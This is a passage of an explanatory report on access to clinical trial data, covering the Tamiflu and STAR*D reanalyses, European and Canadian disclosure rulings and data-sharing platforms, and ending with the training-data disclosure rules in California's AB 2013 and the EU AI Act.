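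Tamiflu appeared to prevent one case of pneumonia for every 100 people treated, but details in the trial reports made that result less certain. Patients reported these cases, and investigators recorded them without verifying them. No trial had defined pneumonia or any other complication, and no treatment trial reported Tamiflu's effect on pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials could not settle whether the drug reduces complications. Publishing more of the trial documents would not fix this, because the necessary diagnoses were never made.

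The harms were easier to measure. For every 28 adults treated with Tamiflu, one extra person felt nauseated, and for every 22, one extra person vomited. In the prevention trials, there was one extra case of psychiatric problems for every 94 people given the drug. In two of the main treatment trials, psychiatric problems also became more common as the dose rose. But people treated with Tamiflu had less diarrhea and fewer heart problems than those on placebo.

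The reports also exposed weaknesses in the trials. In 11 Tamiflu studies the placebo did not look identical to the drug, so some patients or doctors might have guessed who was taking which. The reviewers also suspected that the placebos contained active substances, which could hide a side effect by causing it in both groups.

### Which patients to count

A rival analysis appeared within a year. Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, used individual participant data that Roche supplied for nine trials with 4,328 patients. They concluded that Tamiflu reduced both chest complications and hospital admissions. Roche paid for the work through an unrestricted grant to a foundation. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine reprints the authors' statement that neither Roche nor the foundation had any part in the analysis (CEBM, 2015).

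Much of the disagreement came from a choice about whom to count. The trials enrolled people with symptoms of influenza, but only about two thirds turned out to have the virus. Jefferson and colleagues counted everyone who had been randomly assigned to a treatment, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat population. Dobson and colleagues based their headline results on patients with confirmed influenza, though they also analyzed the full group. The NHS's *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, an appraisal for British health workers, gives some of the results for both groups:

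| Effect of Tamiflu in adults | Infected patients (Dobson) | All patients (Dobson) | All patients (Jefferson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of symptoms | 25.2 hours sooner | 17.8 hours sooner | 16.8 hours sooner |
| Chest complications treated with antibiotics | 3.8 points lower | 3.0 points lower | No matching measure |
| Hospital admission | 1.1 points lower | No significant difference | No significant difference |

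The two teams hardly disagreed about symptoms. If Tamiflu helps only people who have influenza, and two thirds of patients have it, a benefit of 25 hours for the infected should shrink to about 17 hours for the whole group, which is close to what both teams found. Dobson and colleagues mainly asked what the drug does to influenza, while Jefferson and colleagues asked what happens when doctors give it to people who seem to have influenza. Most doctors face the second question, because they usually prescribe before a test could confirm the virus. Outside a trial, fewer of their patients will be infected, so the average benefit will be even smaller.

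Counting only infected patients also risks biasing the comparison. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but the trials confirmed many infections later, partly by looking for a fourfold rise in antibodies. Tamiflu appears to make that rise less likely. Jefferson and colleagues found that the share of patients who had it was about 5 percentage points lower on the drug than on placebo. The drug may therefore have caused some patients who had influenza to be left out of the "infected" group.

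This matters if the people the test misses are not typical of those infected. In an invented example, 1,000 people on Tamiflu and 1,000 on placebo all have influenza, and 20 in each group go into hospital. The antibody test misses 100 of the people on Tamiflu. If those 100 are typical, they include two of the hospital patients, and the admission rate among the remaining 900 is still 2%. If they include eight of the hospital patients, the rate falls to 12 in 900, or 1.3%. The drug would then seem to prevent a third of admissions, even though both groups had the same number.

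In the real trials this effect was probably too small to explain the whole result. Investigators classed 66% of the Tamiflu group and 68% of the placebo group as infected, a gap of about 50 patients. Among infected patients, nine on Tamiflu and 22 on placebo were admitted to hospital. At the placebo group's rate, the larger Tamiflu group would have had more than 25 admissions. For misclassification to account for the difference, at least 16 of the roughly 50 patients missing from the infected group would have had to be admitted, when fewer than 2% of patients in the trials were. With so few admissions, chance is a more plausible alternative explanation. The trials also recorded admissions for any cause, so some may have been unrelated to influenza.

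The result for chest complications has a different weakness, because the trials set no rules for when doctors should prescribe antibiotics and required no test for bacterial infection. A prescription might therefore reflect a doctor's caution as much as a patient's illness. Dobson and colleagues found a difference in antibiotic prescribing, but Jefferson and colleagues had looked for complications serious enough to be recorded as such. In *Oseltamivir for influenza*, Jones, Hama and Del Mar (2015) replied for the Cochrane side that their review had found too little evidence of an effect on serious complications or hospital admission. They also had interests to declare, as Hama had written two books on Tamiflu's harms and given expert opinions or testimony in 14 cases of suspected adverse reactions.

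The teams agreed closely on nausea and vomiting. Dobson and colleagues found no increase in psychiatric problems, but they studied only people taking the drug as treatment, and the clearest sign of such problems in the Cochrane review came from people taking it for prevention. Most of these disagreements were about which question to ask and which records to trust, so individual participant data could not resolve them.

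### Later evidence on hospital admission

Further trials, most of them not funded by Roche, have given outsiders data on more patients. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) combined 15 trials with 6,166 infected patients aged 12 and over. The best estimate was that oseltamivir reduced the risk of a first hospital admission by about a fifth (risk ratio 0.79, confidence interval 0.48 to 1.29), but the data were also compatible with it halving the risk or raising it by more than a quarter.

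Eight of the 15 entries in that analysis were unpublished Roche reports, including one on a trial of 1,447 people. The team downloaded them from the archive that the Cochrane reviewers had put online. Several reports did not include the number of hospital patients with confirmed influenza, so the team worked it out. They took each hospital patient's identification number from the written accounts of serious adverse events and used it to look up that person's test results elsewhere in the report. The team had no part in the original dispute, and they could use the documents nine years after their release without needing Roche's permission.

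The result again depended on which patients were counted. In Roche's trials alone, Tamiflu appeared to reduce hospital admissions among infected patients. When Hanula and colleagues counted everyone in those trials, the risk ratio was 0.68, with an interval of 0.40 to 1.14, which includes no effect. They suggest that misclassified infections may have contributed to the earlier result. Other possible reasons are that newer tests detect milder cases and that resistance to the drug has become more common.

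Only about 0.8% of patients in the control groups were admitted to hospital, which makes any effect on admissions hard to detect. Hanula and colleagues calculate that, with an admission rate of 1%, a trial would need 30,716 people to have a good chance of finding a 30% reduction. The 15 trials together had about a fifth of that number.

These were mostly people who were not very ill. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a 2016 review of the dispute, found no randomized trials that could be pooled to show whether the drug prevents severe outcomes. Observational studies suggested that it saves lives among severely ill patients, but they are weaker evidence because patients who get a drug early may differ in other ways from those who do not. Opening the files showed that the published case for governments' purchases had been much weaker than it looked, but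 not that they should have bought no Tamiflu. The review still recommended keeping stockpiles for patients with severe influenza.

### Europe's argument over commercial secrets

The reviewers' 2011 request to EMA succeeded partly because two other Cochrane researchers had spent three years fighting the agency. In 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, in Copenhagen, asked EMA for protocols and clinical study reports on two weight-loss drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. EMA refused, arguing that release would harm the companies' commercial interests and that removing personal data would take too much work.

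Gøtzsche and Jørgensen complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies. EU law lets an agency withhold a document if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires release. The Ombudsman inspected the documents and in 2010 found no commercially confidential information in them. The reports already identified patients by number, and the only personal data to remove were the names of authors and investigators, which would be quick to black out. EMA gave in and released the documents.

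EMA also adopted a general disclosure policy, Policy 0043, late in 2010. It lets anyone request documents that the agency holds, including clinical study reports on drugs it has finished assessing. CPhI Online's *EMA releases new document disclosure policy* reports that the agency promised "the widest possible access" but would still black out commercially confidential information and personal data.

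Companies soon used the policy to request documents on each other's drugs. In 2013, two companies whose drugs were targeted sued to stop EMA from releasing the documents: AbbVie, over study reports on its arthritis drug Humira, and InterMune, over documents on Esbriet, a treatment for lung scarring. Both argued that the entire reports were confidential because rivals could learn from them how to design trials and win approval.

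The EU's General Court issued orders in April 2013 blocking publication while it considered the cases. To get these orders, the companies had to show an arguable case and a risk of serious harm that a later judgment could not repair. They did not yet have to prove that the documents were confidential. In November the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set the orders aside, ruling that the judge had misapplied the test for irreparable harm.

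The AbbVie and InterMune cases both ended without a final ruling on whether study reports are confidential, so for several more years companies could still argue that an entire report was secret. AbbVie withdrew its case in April 2014 after EMA accepted a version of the reports with some passages blacked out. The Ombudsman then opened an inquiry into whether those redactions were justified.

### The PTC and MSD rulings

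PTC Therapeutics sued to keep EMA from releasing a report on Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential because a competitor could use it as a guide to developing and registering a rival drug. The General Court rejected that argument in February 2018. The AI company xAI has made a comparable trade secret claim against California's training data law.

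EMA had already removed passages covering batch numbers, materials and equipment, exploratory laboratory tests, the method for measuring the drug in patients' blood, and discussions with the FDA about the trial's design. It had also removed dates that might identify a patient. PTC wanted the rest withheld too.

The court held that no general presumption of confidentiality protects clinical study reports. A company has to point to particular passages and explain how releasing each one would harm its commercial interests. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical. PTC had not met that standard.

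On the same day, the court ruled against MSD Animal Health, which had objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for pets. MSD similarly claimed that the reports were confidential as a whole. EMA had blacked out the concentration range of the active ingredient, details of an internal standard for laboratory tests, and references to future development plans. The court applied the same test and allowed EMA to release the rest.

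Both companies appealed to the Court of Justice. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the court, sided with them and recommended generally treating such reports as confidential. The court dismissed both appeals in January 2020. It held that an agency may sometimes rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but never has to, and may examine each document instead.

In practice, a company must now say which sentence would cause which harm, something Roche never did for the Cochrane reviewers. When EMA and the companies went through the reports this way, they mostly withheld details of how to make or measure the drug and very little about what it did to patients.

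### Canada's contract problem

The Tamiflu reviewers were asked for another confidentiality agreement in Canada. In 2014 the country had passed Vanessa's Law, named after a teenager who died after taking a prescription drug. The law allows the health minister to disclose confidential business information about a medicine in certain circumstances, according to *First judicial consideration of Vanessa's Law*, an account by the law firm Smart & Biggar. Peter Doshi asked the regulator, Health Canada, for complete trial reports and data on Tamiflu, Relenza and three human papillomavirus vaccines. Health Canada would provide them only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused.

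In *Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the Federal Court considered whether Health Canada's refusal to release the files was reasonable. Health Canada treated everything in the companies' files as confidential business information and required everyone who applied for access to keep them secret. The court found this blanket policy unreasonable because it worked against one of the purposes of Vanessa's Law. Health Canada had also failed to use the discretion that the law gave it, because it applied one rule to everybody.

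The judge, Sébastien Grammond, could have told Health Canada to reconsider, but he ordered it to release the files. *Precedent pushing practice* (Doshi, 2018) reports that the order covered "complete copies of all sections of all clinical study reports" and the electronic datasets, including participant-level records. The order left little room for commercial redactions and went well beyond what EMA publishes. *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher*, by the law firm Bereskin & Parr, calls parts of the decision on confidential business information "difficult to rationalize."

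New regulations in 2019 made disputes like Doshi's less likely. Once Health Canada has decided whether to approve a drug, most of the clinical information in the application stops being confidential business information. The only exceptions are tests and methods that the company alone uses, and clinical information that it did not rely on to support the application. Health Canada removes personal details and publishes the rest online, and people can also request documents from older applications.

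This approach avoids much of the argument seen in the European courts, because the regulations define in advance which kinds of information count as secret. Health Canada does not have to weigh the likely harm from releasing each sentence. The second exception could still matter to an auditor, because a trial that a company chose not to rely on may be the one with disappointing results.

### What EMA and the FDA publish now

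Policy 0043 made EMA answer requests, and the later Policy 0070 requires it to publish trial reports without being asked. According to Citeline's *Wait over for landmark EMA policy on trial data access*, Policy 0070 covers applications for new drugs submitted after January 1, 2015, and EMA publishes the reports after approval. The first release, in October 2016, included over 100 clinical reports, according to Citeline's *It's Started*.

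Companies propose what to black out, and EMA decides whether to accept it. The agency reported that in the first year of publication, only about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages had commercial redactions. Very little of what companies submitted met the agency's definition of confidential, although they had feared that publication would expose large amounts of confidential material.

EMA suspended the publication policy in 2018 because it lacked staff time while moving from London to Amsterdam after Britain voted to leave the European Union. Pink Sheet's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies Ahead Of Relaunching Clinical Data Transparency* describes the suspension as a way of keeping the agency's other work going. EMA made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. EMA's *Clinical data publication* says that the agency resumed publishing data on other medicines with new active substances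 if its experts gave their opinion on them in September 2023 or later, and that the first of those packages came out in January 2024. For about five years, researchers who wanted reports on most newly approved drugs had to request them individually, even though the official policy was to publish them.

The next expansion began in 2025. Covington & Burling's *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications* (2024) says it covers applications submitted from that April, including those that EMA rejects or companies withdraw. It also covers major new uses of existing drugs. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024), a presentation by the head of EMA's publication team, lists generic drugs and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) among the exclusions. Assessing a drug usually takes more than a year, so most reports from the first applications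 under the wider rules would not reach the public until 2026 or later.

The published packages have gaps that matter for the audits described so far. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* lists their contents as summaries, study reports, protocols, blank sample case report forms and descriptions of statistical methods. The policy also includes a plan to publish data on individual patients, but EMA has not put that part into effect. The packages leave out the kind of patient listings that revealed suicidal behavior under the label "emotional lability" in Study 329. Hanula and colleagues probably could not have used such a package to match hospital patients to their test results. The policy does not cover older drugs like Tamiflu unless a company applies for a major new use, so researchers still have to request those files.

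The FDA has changed much less. It publishes its own scientific reviews of the drugs it approves, sometimes in great detail, but it generally treats companies' study reports as confidential. US law also gives companies more protection than the European rulings do. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about grocery stores, the Supreme Court held that a business doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information can count as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most unpublished study reports could meet the first condition simply because companies have always kept them private.

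In 2018, the FDA started a pilot program to publish study reports and invited companies to volunteer up to nine newly approved drugs. Only Janssen took part, with its prostate cancer treatment Erleada, and the FDA ended the pilot in 2020.

Requests under the US Freedom of Information Act can take a very long time. When a group of scientists and doctors asked for the records behind the approval of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, the FDA offered to process 500 pages a month. At that rate, processing the roughly 329,000 pages it first estimated would have taken about 55 years. In January 2022, a federal judge in Texas ordered the agency to produce 55,000 pages a month.

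The FDA has recently begun to publish its rejection letters, in which it tells a company why it will not yet approve a drug. In July 2025 it released more than 200 of them, mostly for products it had since approved. That September it said it would publish new letters soon after sending them. Outsiders can use the letters to show that a company described a rejection too favorably to its investors. But the letters contain only the FDA's account of the problems, with confidential commercial information blacked out, so outsiders cannot use them to reanalyze a trial.

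## Data-sharing platforms: who asks for trial data and what they do with it

Regulators publish study reports but rarely the records of individual patients, so outsiders usually have to request those records from the company that ran the trial. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (Modi, Kichenadasse and colleagues, 2023) reports that no US or EU rule required companies to share such records at the time, but that most large drug companies had set up a way to request them. Three prominent platforms are the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project; ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, which GSK started; and Vivli, a nonprofit.

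### Two reviews of a bone growth product

YODA began in 2011 with a single product, rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow. The medical device maker Medtronic sold it, and surgeons used it to fuse bones in the spine. The project's first task was to get two independent analyses of the patient records from all of the product's trials, published and unpublished (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018, *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*).

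Teams led by Rongwei Fu and Mark Simmonds published their reviews in June 2013. Both found that the protein had little or no clinical advantage over the older method, a graft of the patient's own bone, and neither could rule out a higher risk of cancer. Fu's team also concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms.

The records had been very useful to the two teams commissioned to study them. Medtronic then offered the same records to any researcher with a suitable proposal, but only four asked. All four got the data. Two published papers and the other two ran out of time. Nobody asked after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data in the summer of 2015.

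### How a request works

Johnson & Johnson has been YODA's main partner since 2014. A researcher picks trials from a public list and submits a proposal that names the team, the question and the planned analysis. YODA's reviewers and the company then each assess the proposal without knowing who submitted it. YODA's reviewers judge whether the question is clear, useful and answerable with the data. The company checks whether it has the necessary variables, can make the records anonymous and has already done a similar analysis. YODA makes the final decision, although its industry partners pay the costs.

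The researcher's institution then signs a renewable one-year data use agreement. It forbids researchers from trying to identify patients, passing on the data, or using the data for commercial purposes or in litigation. Researchers must also tell the company about any notable safety finding. Someone who discovered another Study 329 this way could publish the finding but not use the data to sue.

Approved researchers normally work on a secure server and cannot download anything. Ross and colleagues concede that early users found the system hard to learn, sometimes lost work when it shut down, and had trouble adding trials from elsewhere. The last problem is serious for anyone who wants to pool trials of rival drugs.

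By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 Johnson & Johnson trials that were not listed as available, and were told that 83 of them could not be shared. Most of the 83 were too recent, fell outside the policy or concerned a product that regulators had not yet approved. None was withheld because the company could not adequately hide patients' identities.

The other platforms also require a proposal, a review of its scientific merit and a legal agreement. Approval for Roche's trials on Vivli usually takes two to five months, according to the data notice in the trial report *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*. Vivli's standard workspace is free for 365 days and then carries a daily fee, according to the notice in *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*. The reanalysis of Study 329 took about two years, longer than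 that free period.

### Who asks, and for what

Ann Marie Navar and colleagues made an early count of requests to YODA, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and a smaller scheme for Bristol-Myers Squibb's trials. According to the summary in Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016), researchers had requested only 15.5% of the available trials and published one paper. Use has grown since, judging by YODA's figures in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) and Vivli's running totals (2026).

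| Date | Platform | Trials listed | Requests | Approvals or signed agreements | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Three platforms together | 3,255 | 234 | 113 | 1 |
| August 2018 | YODA, Johnson & Johnson trials | 270 | 100 | 90 | 12 |
| January 2025 | YODA | Not given | Not given | 431 | 157 |
| October 2026 | Vivli | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |

An undated Yale guide, *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, reports a higher count for YODA of 215 publications from 166 projects. The platforms differ in how often they refuse requests. By August 2018, YODA had rejected none of the 100 requests, though it sent 36 back for revision. Vivli has denied 281 requests, and researchers have withdrawn another 865.

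Few people who request trial data want to check the original result. In Navar's count, only five of the 113 agreements were for this. Most of the rest were to study new questions, such as which patients respond best to a treatment. At YODA, 24 of the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data mentioned validating earlier research, but applicants could list several purposes. Reanalyses are even rarer among publications. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) found that only three of 88 publications based on data from the three main platforms were reanalyses, including one of Study 329.

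The pattern also appears outside industry. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 172 requests made between 2000 and 2016 to a US government archive of heart, lung and blood studies. Two of those requests aimed to reproduce a published result.

These counts may understate how often researchers check trial results. *Best practice for analysis of shared clinical trial data* (Hollis, Fletcher and colleagues, 2016), a guide by statisticians from industry and universities, advises anyone who receives trial data to repeat the main analysis first, to make sure they understand the files. A team studying obesity may therefore confirm a drug trial's result before starting its own analysis and never mention it. It is not known how many teams follow this advice.

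Checking is also unrewarding work. About two thirds of the projects in Navar's count had no direct funding. At YODA, 19 of the first 82 projects to get Johnson & Johnson data stopped early because the researchers lacked the time or the statistical skill. A paper that confirms an accepted result is hard to publish, and some statisticians doubt that it is worth writing. The scientists behind a large British trial on badgers, quoted by Burgwinkel and colleagues, called routine repetition of analyses before publication "a misuse of relatively scarce expertise," but a later reanalysis of their trial reached substantially different results.

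Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues studied YODA's influence in *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared* (2025). They searched for later papers that used patient records from 294 Johnson & Johnson trials on the platform and found 1,699, of which 31% were by people other than the original investigators. They credited YODA with fostering "substantial scholarship." But 31% is about 530 papers, and YODA itself counted only 157 publications two weeks after the search ended, so most of the outsiders' papers must have used data obtained some other way. Several of the authors work for Johnson & Johnson or help run YODA. The study also sorted papers only into pooled and secondary analyses, so it can't show how many checked an original result.

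### Checking ordinary trials

Siebert and colleagues directly tested whether outsiders can check the main trials behind approved medicines. They listed 292 such trials for medicines that the EU approved from 2017 to 2019, picked 62 at random and asked the companies for the patient records. They received records for ten trials, after a median wait of 253 days.

Researchers could not get data from 52 trials, 40 of which belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy. The most common reason, given for 13 trials, was that patients were still being followed up. Confidentiality was the reason for nine and privacy for one. Pfizer turned down one request because it saw too little scientific merit in the plan, although a journal's reviewers had already approved it and YODA accepted it. Modi and colleagues report that about half of the patient-level data behind new medicines is not open to requests.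 For three top-selling cancer drugs (nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pomalidomide), data from 90% of the trials on the label was not open to requests.

All ten reanalyses supported the original conclusions. One researcher reanalysed each trial from its protocol without seeing the published results, and two colleagues then compared the new results with the published ones. The results matched immediately for five trials. For the other five, they matched after the researcher investigated the differences, using the company's own analysis plan where needed. None of the ten trials had changed its main outcome. Siebert and colleagues say their findings agree with *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018), an earlier survey of two journals that require authors to share data.

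Ten trials is a small number, however. If one trial in five were unreliable, ten chosen at random would all pass about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). These ten were not chosen at random, because the companies decided which records to release. The test also covered only main outcomes, while many of the problems in Study 329 concerned side effects. In two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the company had deleted patients' body weights to anonymize the data, so the team could not check the drug's effect on weight.

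Florian Naudet, a member of the same team, led a second test that avoided some of the refusals by sampling 62 trials already listed on the three platforms. *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research* reports that delays over contracts and peer review stopped the project in early 2024. By then the team had reanalyzed 21 trials and reproduced 18, and a second statistician had yet to look at the other three. The team had reanalyzed none of the 22 trials it picked from ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com.

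### STAR\*D

The reanalysis of STAR\*D, the largest study of antidepressants ever run, had a very different result. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded the $35 million study, which enrolled 4,041 patients. Everyone started on citalopram, and those who did not recover could try up to three more treatments. In a 2006 summary, the investigators reported a cumulative remission rate of 67% after four treatments. Doctors and newspapers have repeated that figure ever since, often as "nearly 70%."

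Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, got the patient records from the institute's archive and arrived at 35%. No company blocked their access. The original investigators told them that the data were already in the public domain and that they were not interested in redoing the analysis themselves.

Part of the gap comes from how the 67% was calculated. The 2006 summary gave remission rates of 36.8%, 30.6%, 13.7% and 13.0% for the four treatments in turn, and combined them like this:

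1 − (0.632 × 0.694 × 0.863 × 0.870) = 0.67

Each number in the brackets is the share of patients who did not recover at that step. Multiplying them assumes that everyone who did not recover on one treatment went on to the next, and did as well on it as the patients who actually tried it. But more patients dropped out at each step than recovered. Applying the four rates only to the patients who started each treatment gives about 1,860 remissions among 3,671 people, or roughly half.

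The rest of the gap comes from who was counted and how recovery was measured. The protocol called for the Hamilton scale, scored over the telephone by raters who did not know where the patient was in the study. The summary used a questionnaire that patients filled in at the clinic, which the protocol had ruled out as a research measure. Pigott and colleagues used the Hamilton scale and counted patients with no final score as not recovered. They excluded 931 people without a high enough Hamilton score at the start, including 99 who already counted as recovered. They also excluded 125 people who had recovered before they began their next treatment. When they used the questionnaire to fill in missing final scores, the recovery rate rose from 35.0% to 41.3%.

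The investigators replied in *The STAR\*D Data Remain Strong*. They objected that the reanalysis had excluded 941 patients, many of whom had improved a lot, under rules made up afterward. They considered the questionnaire the better guide because patients completed it at every visit, so it captured people who later dropped out. They also pointed out that the 2006 article had stated its assumption about dropouts, and that the 67% was a secondary estimate a journal editor had asked for.

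Their last argument is weaker. The first treatment alone produced remission in 28% of patients on the Hamilton scale, so a total of 35% would leave only 7 points for the other three treatments. They say their own papers disprove this. But only 1,439 of the 3,671 patients, or 39%, went on to a second treatment. If a quarter of those recovered, that would add about 10 points, so a total in the high thirties on the Hamilton scale is quite plausible. The share of patients who got better was not 67%, but the reanalysts' 35%, which they stood by in Psychiatric Times (2024), is a cautious estimate, since some dropouts had probably recovered.

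In a later preprint from the same group, *Restoring STAR\*D*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data on patients who added a second drug to citalopram. They conclude that the original analysis wrongly included 124 people, 54 of them already in remission. In the reanalysis, remission on the Hamilton scale fell from about 30% to about 25% with either drug, a difference that could be due to chance. The original investigators had never published what may be the more important result, that new suicidal thoughts appeared in 13.9% of patients who added buspirone and 3.6% of those who added bupropion. The preprint's authors did not expect this and can't explain it, so it needs to be tested in other data.

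### Why the two kinds of check disagree

Checks of randomly chosen trials have mostly confirmed the original results, but the best-known reanalyses have not. Much of the difference comes from how people choose which trials to reanalyze. Edmund Pigott had been publishing criticisms of STAR\*D before his team obtained the full data, and Study 329 was already notorious before researchers reanalyzed it.

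| Trials reanalyzed | How they were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main trials behind EU approvals (Siebert and colleagues) | At random, but companies released only 10 of 62 | 10 of 10 confirmed |
| Trials listed on the platforms (Naudet) | At random, unfinished | 18 of 21 confirmed, 3 unresolved |
| Reanalyses among the platforms' first 88 publications | By the reanalysts | 1 confirmed, 2 disputed |
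| Published reanalyses in a 2014 review, cited by Burgwinkel and colleagues | By the reanalysts | 35% reached different conclusions |

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 trials are badly misreported. A random sample of 10 trials will include none of them about 60% of the time. Suppose also that critics read the articles and protocols, choose 40 trials that look wrong, and are right about 20. Half of their reanalyses will overturn the original result, although 95% of all trials are sound. If journals prefer reanalyses that contradict the original, the share of published reanalyses that do so will be even higher.

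The two kinds of check also examine different results. Siebert and colleagues tested each trial's main outcome. The 67% figure was not a main outcome of STAR\*D, and for the patients who added a second drug, the main measure barely changed. Someone doing a routine check might well have passed that part of the study and missed both the inflated 67% figure and the suicidal thoughts.

The critics are not always right. Hollis and colleagues warn that some people who request data have an interest in refuting the original findings, and that even a neutral analyst usually knows the published result before choosing a method. They recommend writing down the analysis plan before seeing the data. The same precaution would help anyone who searches a training corpus for the cause of a behavior they already suspect.

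### Does the chance of a check keep companies honest?

Low use would matter less if the chance of scrutiny made companies report their trials more carefully. Burgwinkel and colleagues make a similar argument about mistakes. They describe a trial of a program to help people manage chronic lung disease. A coding error had swapped the two groups, so the program at first appeared to help patients when it had actually harmed them. Burgwinkel and colleagues argue that if the researchers had been required to share their data and code at publication, others might have caught the error sooner, and better documentation might have prevented it. This is a reasonable guess about one case, and the researchers found the error themselves.

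Measuring deterrence would mean comparing how often companies misreport trials with and without open data. The studies of the platforms count requests, refusals and papers, so they don't measure it directly. The ten clean results that Siebert and colleagues obtained could reflect deterrence, or companies could have been more willing to release trials that had nothing wrong with them. The FDA routinely reanalyzes patient records when it reviews a drug, so a company seeking US approval expects an expert check whether or not outsiders get the data.

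One of the ten trials is evidence against a strong effect. It tested two doses of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, and its protocol allowed a test of the lower dose only if the higher one worked. The higher dose failed, but the 2019 article still reported a favorable result for the lower dose and described the effects of both as clinically meaningful. The sponsor, Johnson & Johnson's Janssen, had been sharing data through YODA for five years.

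There is better evidence that companies care about their reputation for openness. Siebert and colleagues cite the Good Pharma Scorecard, which rates companies on transparency, and report that sharing improved after companies learned how they were doing. But this improvement doesn't show whether companies report results honestly.

Data sharing could deter misreporting, but how strongly depends on the odds that a misreported trial gets checked. Navar counted five checks among 3,255 trials, but the odds are higher for a misreported trial because people tend to check trials that look suspicious. The threat is weakened because companies can often delay or refuse access, and the platforms' agreements rule out lawsuits based on what a researcher finds. By contrast, journalists, rivals and lawyers could search a published training corpus without asking the developer's permission.

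## California's and the EU's training data disclosure laws

California's AB 2013 and Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act require developers to describe their training data but do not require them to publish it. Lawmakers wrote these provisions mainly for consumers and for people whose work or personal data might be in the training data. An auditor who wants to know why a model behaves as it does gets only the same descriptions.

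### California's twelve items

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who builds a generative AI system for the California public, or substantially modifies one, whether or not users pay. It reaches back to systems released since January 2022 and exempts only those used solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defense. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. According to the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the summary has to cover at least these items:

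1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether it includes personal information
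8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the system used synthetic data (data that a model generated)

A developer can answer several of these with a yes or a no. The law doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and California had issued no guidance on that when the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj wrote *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* in January 2026. It also doesn't require proportions, so a developer can list the web, books and user conversations as sources without disclosing if one of them made up 90% of the corpus.

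### The EU's template

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training." The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Unlike California, the EU prescribes a form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a six-page template with these fields:

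| Field | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Names of the provider and model, types of data (text, images and so on), the rough size of each, and the latest collection date |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a description of the rest |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and what other private data it obtained |
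| 2.3 Crawled and scraped data | Names of its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of content and the main domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on data from users of its models or other services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether it trained on other models' output, and which models |
| 2.6 Other data | Anything that does not fit above |
| 3. Data processing | How it respected opt-outs from text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content |

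Developers report the size of their training data in very wide bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as one a thousand times smaller.

The most demanding field concerns crawlers, the programs that visit websites and copy their pages. A provider must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them, although small companies can give a shorter list. An auditor could use this list to see whether a model learned mostly from forums, news sites or online shops. For licensed data, the provider only has to say whether it has deals with rights holders and for which types of data, so it can keep its partners' names secret.

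The template requires developers to name the models that produced any synthetic data. A summary for Olmo 3 would therefore list both Qwen 3 models, but would not have to identify which one wrote the better answers and which wrote the worse ones.

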